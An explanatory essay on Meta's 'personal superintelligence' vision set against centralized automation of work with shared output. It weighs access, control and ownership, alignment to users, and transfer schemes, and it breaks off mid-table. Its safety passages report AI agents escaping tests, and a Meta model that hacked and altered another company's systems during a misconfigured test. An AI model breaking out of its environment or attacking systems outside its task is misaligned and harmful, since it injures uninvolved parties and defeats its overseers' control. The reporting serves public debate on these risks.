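# Personal superintelligence or centralized automation of work: who would benefit from advanced AI, and who would hold power

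## What Zuckerberg proposed and what he set it against

On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words, that others in the AI industry wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He said Meta aimed instead to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", which each person would direct towards what they value in their own life. The two visions differ over who should direct very capable AI and how everybody else would gain from it.

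Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It was still theoretical in August 2026, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. Meta uses the word more broadly. It is the company's preferred term for smarter-than-human AI, according to a Wall Street Journal interview carried by Mint, *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it*, and Zuckerberg also applies it to products that are steps toward such AI. Each person would have an agent, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks for them. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* gives the examples of rearranging a calendar and paying for a flight. "Dole" is an old, unflattering word for unemployment relief. The neutral term is "transfer", meaning income that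 people receive without working for it, such as a basic income or a dividend from a public fund.

Zuckerberg gave few reasons in the letter. He reported that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, though slowly, and concluded that superintelligence was in sight and the open question was what to direct it towards. He based his case for individuals on history. Two hundred years ago, he said, 90% of people farmed to eat, and technology then freed most of them to spend time on science, health, culture and relationships as they chose. He expected AI to produce abundance too, but thought a personal system would matter more to people's lives because it would help them reach their own goals. He did not name any company that held the opposing view, or explain how the dole under that view would work or who would pay it.

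Zuckerberg also predicts in the letter that personal devices such as glasses will become "our primary computing devices", because an agent has to know its user well to be useful, and glasses can see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. He also warns that Meta will have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was news at the time because Meta had made its name in AI with Llama, a family of models with open weights, meaning that the trained parameters are published so other people can run and alter the models on their own machines. (Strictly, "open source" would also include the code and the training data.) Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read the warning as a shift and a sign that Meta might be about to scale back its open releases.

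### From the letter to the Muse agent

Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was proprietary. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit Meta had set up in 2025 to build personal superintelligence, released it in April 2026. Ars Technica judged it a clean break from Llama in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Zuckerberg said that open models would follow in the same family. Meta had also planned to release its personal agent around then but delayed it to make it more secure, a Meta vice president told Reuters in a report published by Khaleej Times as *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026).

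Zuckerberg took the argument to the public that summer. On 23 July, Meta began an advertising campaign that presented it as the optimist among AI companies and its competitors as sellers of fear, which Axios covered in *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). Five days later, The Wall Street Journal ran Zuckerberg's op-ed *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). Quotations in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) show that the op-ed already contained the three principles of his later, longer essay. Zuckerberg also predicted that if superintelligence spreads widely, there will be more jobs and more people will work in small firms, in a passage that Fox Business quoted in *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*.

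Meta's essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August 2026. It is 6,500 words long, about ten times the length of the letter. Its three principles are that prosperity comes from empowering individuals, that the main purpose of superintelligence is invention, and that safety depends on a balance of power, in which no person, company, government or AI can overrule the rest because others can check it. On the same day, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

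On 8 September 2026 Meta launched the agent as Muse, at first only in the United States. It brought Muse to Britain in November, as The Paypers reported in *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). Meta (2026) called the agent "a first step" towards personal superintelligence. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month; Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users. After its next quarterly results Meta reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had activated Muse and that a quarter of them used it daily. It also planned to put the agent on its glasses in November, which Zuckerberg described as having a personal superintelligence at one's side all day, according to Infobae's *Meta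 ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026). This is the looser use of "superintelligence", since an agent that buys groceries and chases refunds is far less capable than one that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything.

### What the essay changed

In the letter, Zuckerberg objected to a way of living in which machines do the work and people wait for their share. In the essay a year later, which does not use the word "dole", he argued against people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and hurry to build it anyway, and against people who think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Journalists at the Journal took him to mean the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI. He comes closest to his old objection when he warns against hoping that an absolute power will "benevolently provide for humanity", and even there he objects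 more to the power than to the provision. In the interview reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he told Mike Allen that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise.

Zuckerberg argues in the essay that employment will grow, so few people should need transfers, which he neither defends nor rejects. If he is wrong about employment, he has offered no plan for the income of people whose work is gone, beyond an agent that is good at teaching new skills. His opponents do address that case, though their answer may be a bad one.

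The essay goes well beyond the letter on invention. In the letter, Zuckerberg expected people to spend their time "creating and connecting", but he now sets invention against automation. Economists have an older, similar distinction between automation and augmentation. AI automates a task when it does the task in a person's place, and it augments a person when it increases what they can do while they stay in the work. The same tool can have either effect. Zuckerberg mentions that Meta's engineers now create apps in a fraction of the time, and an employer could respond to that with more apps or with fewer engineers. Meta laid off 8,000 employees in May 2026, as Mint notes, although the layoffs alone do not show that AI replaced anyone. Choosing to make a product for individuals therefore does not settle whether a company's AI automates or augments, because much depends on what customers and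 employers do with the time saved.

Safety takes up two sentences of the letter and more than half of the essay. Zuckerberg discusses job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons, government tyranny, competition with China and loss of control over AI, and recommends a balance of power as the protection against all of them. He also redefines alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the right goals, to mean pursuing the user's goals rather than the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Somewhat at odds with the rest of the essay, he accepts that any lab will fall behind unless it lets its AI use a substantial amount of compute, the processing capacity that AI systems run on, to improve itself. Such an AI would be directing its own goals, he writes, and his remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to keep the large majority of compute for purposes that people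 choose. This promises only that people will direct most of the compute, which is weaker than the letter's picture of superintelligence in everyone's hands.

Several practical positions also changed. Glasses are now one of several devices through which people could reach their agent. The letter was cautious about releasing open models, but in the essay Zuckerberg promises to resume releasing some and says that restricting the existing open ecosystem would be a mistake. Meta told Axios that it would also open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. The letter does not mention privacy, while in the essay Zuckerberg promises a mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, saying that no one, including him, should decide alone.

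In the essay, Zuckerberg also contrasted Meta with labs that build AI mainly for companies, governments and other institutions. He argued that if those labs lead, power will shift towards institutions. By October, Meta had created a division called Meta Enterprise Platform to sell AI tools to other businesses, Infobae reported. Meta may still earn most of its AI income from individuals, but the difference between its customers and those of the other labs had already become less clear.

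### Two questions in one contrast

In the letter, Zuckerberg pairs central direction of AI with a dole, and individual direction with a tool that people use. This pairing makes the choice look simple, but it isn't necessary. Who directs the AI is a separate question from whether people benefit by using it or by receiving some of the income it produces, so there are four possible combinations.

| | People benefit by using AI | People benefit by receiving income or a share of capacity |
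|---|---|---|
| **A few institutions direct the AI** | Use within limits a supplier sets. Example: Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud | Central direction with transfers. Example: the "dole" of the 2025 letter |
| **Individuals direct the AI** | Individual direction with use. Example: Muse Glimmer on its user's own computer | Individually held allotments of cash or compute. Example (hypothetical): a yearly grant of compute that each adult may use, lend or sell |

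Central direction with transfers is the arrangement Zuckerberg attributes to others, but a real proposal that fits it exactly is harder to find than his sentence suggests. Elon Musk's "universal high income" is relevant to the income part. According to Financial Express' *AI will create more jobs than it destroys* (2026), Musk means plentiful goods more than cash payments, and he predicts that AI and humanoid robots could make goods so plentiful by 2036 that money matters less. His forecast is about how people would live and leaves open who would direct the robots.

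Zuckerberg says he wants individuals to direct the AI they use. A person who downloads Muse Glimmer comes close to this, because they can run the model without Meta's servers and change how it behaves. But a personal computer can only run a small model, since the largest ones need data centres.

Muse is an example of use inside a supplier's limits. Its users do direct it, by choosing the goals, the apps it may open and what it may do there, but Meta supplies the model, runs the machine and decides what the free tier includes. So the product that Meta offers as its first step towards personal superintelligence fits neither option in the letter. The free tier is also partly like a transfer, since people get it without paying and the giver can change the terms. Control is a matter of degree, and Meta could give users more of it, for instance with the encrypted version it has announced, in which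 only the user would hold the key.

Allotments are the least familiar of the four. A government could give every adult the same amount of compute each year. Some people would use it to run agents, and others would sell it to a hospital or a film studio and live partly on the proceeds. Cash could serve a similar purpose if people could use it to hire AI for purposes they choose. Unlike a dole, these allotments would let recipients help decide what AI does through what they run, buy or refuse to sell. Zuckerberg comes near this idea with his planned auction for users who want to pay for extra compute, which he says will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bidders with more money would have more influence in an auction, and an equal allotment would give everyone something to bid with.

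### Access, control and ownership

"Putting power in people's hands" can mean letting them use an AI (access), letting them decide how it behaves (control), or giving them ownership of the model, the compute and the income from both. Each of these can spread widely without the others. The analyst site Serious Insights made part of this point against Zuckerberg's essay in *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, arguing that a personal agent from one of the world's largest platforms is not the same as personal control over AI.

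People can have access, control or ownership without having all three. Someone on the free tier of Muse has access, some control and no ownership. A small shareholder in Meta owns a tiny share of the income from its models but has almost no control, since Meta is, in Zuckerberg's words, "a founder-controlled company". A person living on a basic income may have none of the three, only a payment that somebody else can cut. A dividend from a fund that citizens legally own would be a stronger claim, and closer to ownership.

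Zuckerberg commits most firmly to access, promising free versions for billions of people and extra compute at the lowest possible price. On control, he promises agents that share their users' goals, within limits that he leaves to Meta and the law. He promises very little on ownership. People may own the small businesses they build with their agents, but Meta keeps the infrastructure and the subscriptions, and it plans to charge merchants a fee on purchases made through Muse. People could therefore have capable agents even if Meta keeps the profits, but free agents for everyone would not prove that power had spread.

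The later tests rely on this distinction. Whether people could live without wages depends largely on ownership, and whether they can trust a platform's agent, or glasses that record their lives, depends largely on control. Access matters most when one person's agent deals with another's, and when a user intends harm.

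## The case for giving everyone a superintelligent agent

Most people would accept that if a tool is useful, more people should have it. In Meta's essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg claims something stronger: that spreading superintelligence is also the safest thing to do with it, safer than leaving it with a few careful experts. His argument has five steps, although he does not number them:

1. People hold conflicting values and would make different trade-offs on important issues.
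2. A single superintelligence would have to put some of those values ahead of others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. If a few people, companies or governments hold the power of superintelligence, or if an AI holds it, everyone else does worse.
4. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, and this leads to good outcomes.
5. Superintelligence should therefore spread widely, so that the balance of power favours individuals.

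Zuckerberg thinks no single system could look after everybody, because people disagree about values and engineering does not remove that disagreement. He is rejecting what he calls the conventional view, that researchers with enough time could align one system well enough to do so. He also objects to leaving power in a few hands, even if the people holding it mean well. He writes that, for keeping control over AI, "the most dangerous scenario" would be one in which labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

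He wants the checks to operate between AI systems as well as between people. Agents that serve different people and businesses would compete as firms do in a market, and it would help if several leading labs offered models with different values. He compares this to democratic government. But competing interests have also produced wars and price-fixing, so step 4 depends a good deal on the rules under which people compete. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that an agent adds more to the power of its user than to the power of the company that runs it.

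### One holder or everyone

Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he expects justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. He uses the example to show that a capability that does harm when only one person has it can do good when everyone does.

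He uses a second thought experiment, about cybersecurity, to answer people who think some capabilities are too dangerous to hand out. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses, and all systems would become more secure than they are now. His third example is about business. If only one company had superintelligence, he says, it would outcompete all the others, but an economy in which everyone had it would be more dynamic and would spread its gains more widely.

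All three examples compare a single holder with universal access. They are good arguments against a monopoly, which few people would defend, but they are much less informative about the range in between, where some people and companies have excellent AI, many have something weaker and some have none. Moving from one holder to a thousand might help or hurt the people who still have none, and the examples don't show which.

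Zuckerberg also appeals to history, writing that major advances "rarely originate from established institutions alone". He mentions brothers in a bicycle shop, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity, and a kid in a garage who wanted personal computers for everyone, evidently the Wright brothers, Michael Faraday and Steve Jobs. The Wrights are his best example. They flew in December 1903, nine days after an aircraft funded by the US War Department and built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac.

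Faraday fits less well, because he made his electrical discoveries at the Royal Institution in London, which had employed him for years. The transistor came from Bell Laboratories, and the early internet came from research funded by the US Defense Department. By including the word "alone", Zuckerberg claims only that outsiders matter as well as institutions, which is easy to accept but weak. That is a good reason to let outsiders have powerful tools, but a weaker reason to give everyone an agent from the same few suppliers. Outsiders are valuable partly because they think differently, and billions of people who take advice from the same model may come to think more alike.

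### Alignment to the person who uses the agent

Zuckerberg says most labs treat alignment as a defensive measure that enforces a central set of values. He gives the example of a model that refused to help someone write to families considering a school because it objected to standardized tests on ethical grounds. He says Meta would instead make an agent share its user's goals and values, "not our company's".

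There are good reasons for this. Schools and parents disagree about testing, and an AI company has no special authority to decide the question for them. If the company supplies an agent to a billion people, its opinions could also have far more influence than those of any one employee or adviser.

But the essay uses a person's goals, values and interests interchangeably. Suppose a man who is losing money on sports betting tells his agent to place a bet every evening. His goal is to win the money back, he values thrift, and it is probably in his interest to stop. An agent "aligned to the user" could place the bets, which serves his goal, or refuse, which may serve his interest but starts to overrule him.

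No system can serve everyone's values, but people can still share some limits, such as the legal and safety boundaries that Zuckerberg accepts. Drivers can follow one traffic code without agreeing on where to go. A parent who likes standardized tests and one who hates them can both accept that an agent should not forge a child's results. The superintelligent lawyers in Zuckerberg's example also need a court whose rules bind both sides.

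He doesn't deny any of this. He writes that people in a liberal democracy agree to restrict some freedoms for the common good, and he has given Meta's directors the power to approve safety criteria for its models. He even wants leading AI systems to "encode our values", meaning those of America and its allies, and to spread democratic principles around the world. A small number of suppliers would then be providing a shared set of values. Those values may be good, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with his complaint about centralized dogma.

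So the argument rules out a single AI that decides what a good life is for everyone, but not common limits on many different agents. A defender of Zuckerberg could answer that whoever enforces the limits has power too, and that limits tend to grow. For example, a lab that set out to prevent serious harm might end up with a model that refuses to write a letter about school tests. This is a fair reason to keep the limits few and to involve more than one body in setting them. "Legal boundaries" also differ between countries, and in a country that bans criticism of its government, an agent that obeyed the law would help the government censor its critics.

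Conflicting values are also a reason for people to decide some things together. Brandtzaeg (2026), a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, argues in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that climate change, pandemics and war call for collective judgment. If a town has to ration water, for example, each resident's agent could argue well for that resident, but the town would still need a way to decide. Brandtzaeg agrees with Zuckerberg in rejecting a single central superintelligence, but argues that Zuckerberg mistakes the absence of one centre of control for democracy.

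### What mass adoption would prove

Zuckerberg thinks Meta and its users will be able to tell whether alignment to individuals has worked. He reasons that people will not adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive details and tasks, and will not trust agents that act against their interests. So if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He adds that this should be enough to establish the balance of power that keeps everyone safe.

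The weak point is the assumption that an agent people trust must be serving their interests. People stop trusting an agent when they notice it acting against them, and they may not notice. Suppose an agent books a hotel room for $180 when a similar one nearby costs $150. The user has lost $30, but if they never saw the cheaper room, they have no reason to complain and may be delighted with the service. Mass adoption would show that most users think their agents serve them, but it wouldn't show whether they are right.

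People can also keep using a product they know is bad for them, out of habit or because everyone they know uses it. A teenager may wish that nobody in her class had a certain app and still install it, because being the only one without it would be worse. If installations were counted as approval, hers would be included.

Meta's own Facebook and Instagram, which billions of people use, are the obvious precedent. According to Brandtzaeg, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived people about the safety of its platforms and had enabled others to sexually exploit young users. The finding led to a $375 million penalty, and a judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm. In August 2026 Meta also agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed the two apps to be addictive to children, according to AFP's *Meta chief pushes back on AI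 slowdown calls*. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and none of this shows that the apps harm most of their users. But if a company can mislead people about safety and still have billions of users, adoption alone cannot prove that a product serves people's interests.

Some research covers chatbots, which are closer to agents than social media is. Brandtzaeg cites studies that associate heavier chatbot use with more loneliness and emotional dependence, and Stanford research in which people with small social networks who went to chatbots for emotional support reported lower well-being. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so these associations do not show that the chatbots caused the loneliness. They do show that heavy use and poor well-being can go together, so a company that measures only use could mistake people who are doing badly for satisfied customers.

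Adoption also leaves out people affected by a product they did not choose. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt write for the Lowy Institute that UN investigators documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. They blame rapid expansion with poor moderation for helping the harm spread, and say that cheap access to Facebook did not cause it by itself. A mob that reads a false rumour on Facebook can attack someone who has no account. Even perfect alignment to each user would not protect that person, because the user and the victim want different things.

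Zuckerberg's best reply is that an agent is easier to judge than a social network. A user who asks an agent to get a refund can see whether the money arrives, while an hour of scrolling has no clear goal to check against. People also have to trust an agent far more than a news feed before they let it spend their money, and one serious breach of that trust could drive many of them away. Zuckerberg also wrote that people would be "using and scrutinizing" their agents, so he was relying on more than sales figures. Billions of users would include journalists, security researchers and many suspicious people who compare results.

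This reply works for failures that users can see and that happen often enough for someone to report. It is much weaker for small biases in what an agent recommends, or for effects that take years, such as losing touch with friends. It also fails for rare situations, because an agent could handle a million grocery orders honestly and still behave badly the first time the stakes are much higher. Adoption would be better evidence if independent researchers could compare users with similar people who don't use agents, and check the agents' choices against the alternatives that users never saw.

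### Demand and liability as safeguards

Zuckerberg (2026) applied the same reasoning to the pace of AI development in a post on X on 15 September. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and others were calling for a slowdown after OpenAI revealed that hundreds of its agents had broken out of a test and infiltrated a website. Zuckerberg replied that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely. He wrote that people will not want misaligned agents, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that labs also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

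His example was Muse, which Meta chose to delay for several months without first demanding that its competitors do the same. He also recommended independent evaluators, whom he said Meta already used in several areas, and repeated his promise to commit most compute to serving people. He argued that other labs can do all of these things on their own.

The delay shows that a company can decide to wait without a government order. But it is a single case, and Zuckerberg's essay describes a strong incentive not to wait. He wrote that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A lab that finds a problem shortly before a release has to weigh that lead against the damage to its reputation. Demand will favour caution over speed only if customers are likely to discover the problem.

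Unlike customer demand, liability can cover harm to people who are not customers. But it usually comes late, and the victim has to find out who caused the harm, prove it and have the means to go to court. Meta agreed to its settlement over children and addictive design about twenty years after Facebook opened to the general public. The prospect of such payments may make companies more careful, but no payment could undo the damage from an engineered pandemic, and no company could afford to cover it. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle such irreversible harm. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) On biological weapons, Zuckerberg's essay proposes adjusting the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, which assumes that the early examples will be small.

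### The breach during Meta's test

Five days before the essay came out, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for Meta, had set up the test wrongly and accidentally given the model internet access, according to Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's service. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it also altered the other company's internal systems, as cited in The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

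Irregular said that the incident involved no sophisticated attack and no "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of a closed test environment. This makes it less alarming than the OpenAI incident, in which an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, cited the recent breaches when he asked how Meta or anyone else could control something far more capable. A badly configured test is weak evidence that nobody could control such a system.

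The incident is better evidence for a narrower point, that a model can do what its user wants and still harm others. If the model was simply carrying out its hacking exercise, it was doing what the people in charge of it wanted when it harmed a company that had no part in the test. Alignment to the user would not have prevented this, but a limit on which systems the model may attack could have. Market demand would not have revealed the harm either, because the other company was not choosing whether to buy the model. The number of people who later activated Muse does not show whether Meta has fixed the problem.

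Irregular, an outside evaluator, notified Meta of the breach, which supports Zuckerberg's advice to use evaluators, though Irregular had also made the mistake that let the model onto the internet. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Customers and competitors would learn more about the model's safety from that account than from the model's popularity.

### Others who want AI dispersed

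Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a balance of power several months before Zuckerberg's essay. In *Vitalik*, a translated version of his essay, Buterin (2026) argues that people depend on big government, big business and mass movements for progress but also have good reason to fear them. He wants these forces to check one another and wants competition within each.

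Buterin gives a more detailed account than Zuckerberg of why power concentrates. Someone with twice the resources of a rival can often make more than twice the progress, so a small lead grows. In the past, this growth was limited because large organizations were slow and hard to coordinate, and their ideas and skills leaked to competitors. Automation now lets a few people run an enormous organization. Companies can also sell software that customers can use but cannot inspect, change or control. Buterin argues that control therefore spreads less than before, even though knowledge may spread more widely.

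On this account, a free agent that runs on Meta's servers could be part of the problem. Buterin thinks a company's pursuit of profit takes it further from its users' interests as it grows, and that a larger company gains more from shaping politics and culture in its favour. Zuckerberg expects companies' need for users' trust to prevent this. Buterin would rather force companies to share what they have. He supports common technical standards, a ban on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, and taxes that fall as a company opens its technology. He also favours "adversarial interoperability", in which outsiders build products that connect to a company's service without its permission. For example, a user could reach friends on Instagram through an agent that Meta did not make.

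Some of Meta's products, such as its small open model Muse Glimmer, come closer to what Buterin wants. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card without an internet connection (Sunnetci, 2026). Users can keep it even if Meta changes its plans. Buterin wants projects to plan for this kind of independence from the beginning. ForkLog quotes him as saying that a serious project should have a "decentralization model" alongside its business model, so that power does not collect inside the project.

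The two men also differ over government and which technologies to build. Zuckerberg wants labs to share unfinished models with the US government, and he would consider giving it a temporary advantage in using advanced systems. Buterin worries about technology executives and governments joining forces when they should check each other. In an earlier essay, he doubted that the dominant technological power would reliably be on the good side, according to a commentary in Unchained. He therefore favours technology that mainly protects people, such as tools for better security and privacy. He calls this approach d/acc, with the "d" standing for defence and decentralization, among other things. Zuckerberg would spread general capabilities, and he expects defenders to prevail because they will have more compute.

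Other supporters of dispersed AI object mainly to Meta's role in the plan. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralized AI, shares Zuckerberg's goal but thinks Zuckerberg's plan would balance power among a system's users but not power over the system itself. He compares the result to "home ownership in a company town" (quoted in Shimabukuro 2026, a survey of reactions written with an AI's help). Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press (Chan and Ortutay) that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI. But Lane said only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed, even if they were fully open. He hopes for as much competition as possible, and Zuckerberg also wants several leading labs with different values.

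## The case for automating work and sharing the output

Zuckerberg did not say which rivals he had in mind. VentureBeat took him to mean OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, while Entrepreneur gave the start-up Mechanize as an example. He described their plan as combining three claims: that a few institutions should direct superintelligence, that they should use it to automate all valuable work, and that everyone else should live on transfer payments. Someone can believe one of these and reject the others. Someone can also expect all valuable work to be automated without wanting it to be.

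### What the rivals have said

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Zuckerberg's second claim, but it describes what a system could do and leaves open whether anyone should use it that way. Schools could keep their teachers even if an AI taught better. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to AGI first, which would leave fewer independent projects.

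Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has gone further on both automation and transfers. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) predicted that software would eventually do almost everything and proposed a yearly payment to every adult citizen. But Altman expected people to find new jobs, and his plan left companies competing with one another. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that superintelligence should be cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

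By June 2026, OpenAI's stated aims overlapped with Meta's. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and made a personal AGI for everyone on Earth one of the company's three main goals. They also want an international organization that could slow frontier development, which would centralize control over the pace of AI but not over what people do with it.

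Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that in the long run AI would become so cheap and effective that the current economic system would stop making sense. He thought a large basic income would probably be only a small part of the answer. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to hold the lead in powerful AI, mainly for security. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), suggests basic income as one possibility if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

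In 2023, Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that eventually nobody would need a job, although people could still work for personal satisfaction. Musk has forecast a "universal high income" without proposing a way to fund it.

Mechanize is the clearest case of a company that wants full automation. When Tamay Besiroglu and two colleagues launched it in 2025, they said they aimed to automate the whole economy. They planned to start with simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn office tasks. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that if wages fell, people could still receive rents, dividends and government welfare. But the founders have also argued that competition makes full automation inevitable. If so, a central director would have little to decide.

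| | Central direction | Automating all valuable work | Living on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | Opposes undue concentration of power | Defines AGI by "most" such work | Promises benefits for all, with no mechanism |
| Altman, 2021 | No | Predicts almost all | Proposes a yearly payment, alongside new jobs |
| Altman, 2025 | Opposes it | Predicts that whole classes of jobs will go | Expects new policies, without choosing one |
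| Altman and Pachocki, 2026 | Only over the pace of frontier development | Rejects it | Wants everyone to have a meaningful share |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Only a lead for democracies | Expects it may happen | A possibility if unemployment is unprecedented |
| Musk | Not part of his forecast | Predicts it | Predicts a "high income" for all |
| Mechanize | No | Yes, as its aim | Mentions welfare as one source of income |

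None of them makes all three claims in these texts. The position Zuckerberg argues against combines Mechanize's aim and Altman's payment with a form of central direction that none of them advocates. Public statements are weak evidence of private aims, because a company that wanted to direct the world economy would have little reason to say so. Central direction could also come about without anyone advocating it, if only a few companies, probably including Meta, could afford to run the best systems.

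### Why share the output instead of the tool

There is still a good case for automating work and sharing the output, even if nobody defends every part of the vision. Much work is unpleasant, and people do it because they need the money. A woman who cleans offices at night might rather sleep, see her children in the morning and still be able to pay the rent. If machines did the cleaning and she received enough of what they produced, she would have a freedom that so far has mostly belonged to people with property. Zuckerberg celebrated the technology that released most people from farming, and it is hard to see why technology shouldn't also release people from work in offices.

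A personal agent also helps people in proportion to what they can do with it. A healthy 30-year-old with savings and a business idea might earn a lot with one, but a six-year-old or a man with advanced dementia can't. A mother who spends all day caring for a disabled son may have no time to start a business. An agent could help her by finding a grant or arranging weekend care, but somebody still has to fund the grant and pay the carer. A transfer reaches her whether or not she has the time or skill to make money from AI.

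Transfers can also let people benefit from a dangerous capability without having access to it. An AI that is good at designing vaccines may also be good at designing pathogens. A few supervised laboratories could run it, and everyone else could receive the vaccines and a share of the income. In an April 2026 policy paper, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI similarly argued that some systems may need to be controlled for safety, and that people should be able to take part in the AI economy without access to the most powerful models. In the same month, Altman (2026) accepted in *Our principles* that OpenAI might at times have to trade some user empowerment for more resilience.

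This is a strong argument for restricting a few capabilities, but a much weaker one for letting a few institutions direct AI in general, because most work has nothing to do with pathogens. Governments could tax a competitive industry and share the proceeds without directing it, as Altman proposed in 2021. People who live on transfers might also have little political power to check whoever supervises the dangerous systems.

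### Four ways to share it

A basic income is the simplest transfer. The government collects taxes and pays everyone the same amount at regular intervals, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to 250 million American adults would cost $3 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of what the federal government spent in 2025. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, so if AI replaced workers, the money would run short just when more people needed it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, therefore propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which sellers would collect at the point of sale. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies meter use.)

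With a public wealth fund, people receive money as owners. A government puts assets into the fund, such as oil revenue or company shares, and managers invest them. If the fund pays out only its returns, it can last indefinitely. Norway's fund is the largest in the world at about $2.2 trillion, and it contributes more to the national budget than oil profits do, according to Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. The fund holds roughly $390,000 for each Norwegian. Norway spends the returns on public services, while Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund every year since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

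AI companies could also sign a binding commitment, before they become rich, to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Signing early costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay, and companies can agree more easily while nobody knows which of them will earn such profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

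Suppose that world output is $100 trillion and one company earns $2 trillion in a year. It would owe 1% of $900 billion and 20% of the top $1 trillion, a total of $209 billion. Shared equally among eight billion people, that is about $26 each, so the money would do more good if it went to the poorest. No company has ever earned even $1 trillion in a year. A voluntary promise also works only if the company is willing to keep it or a court can enforce it. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit, but gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

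Allotments of compute would give people computing capacity instead of money. In a podcast interview in 2024, Altman imagined giving everyone a slice of a future model's compute, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. A government might reserve a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity for such allotments and run a market for whatever people did not use. The income from selling an allotment would halve if the price of compute halved, and Altman hopes that intelligence will become too cheap to meter. An allotment would therefore protect people's ability to use AI much better than their ability to pay rent.

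### Altman's 2021 fund in numbers

Altman called his proposal the American Equity Fund and offered it as a conversation starter. It would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in dollars. He assumed that both values would double in ten years and that the tax would then reduce them by 15%.

| | Value in 2021 | After doubling | After a 15% fall | Yearly tax at 2.5% |
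|---|---|---|---|---|
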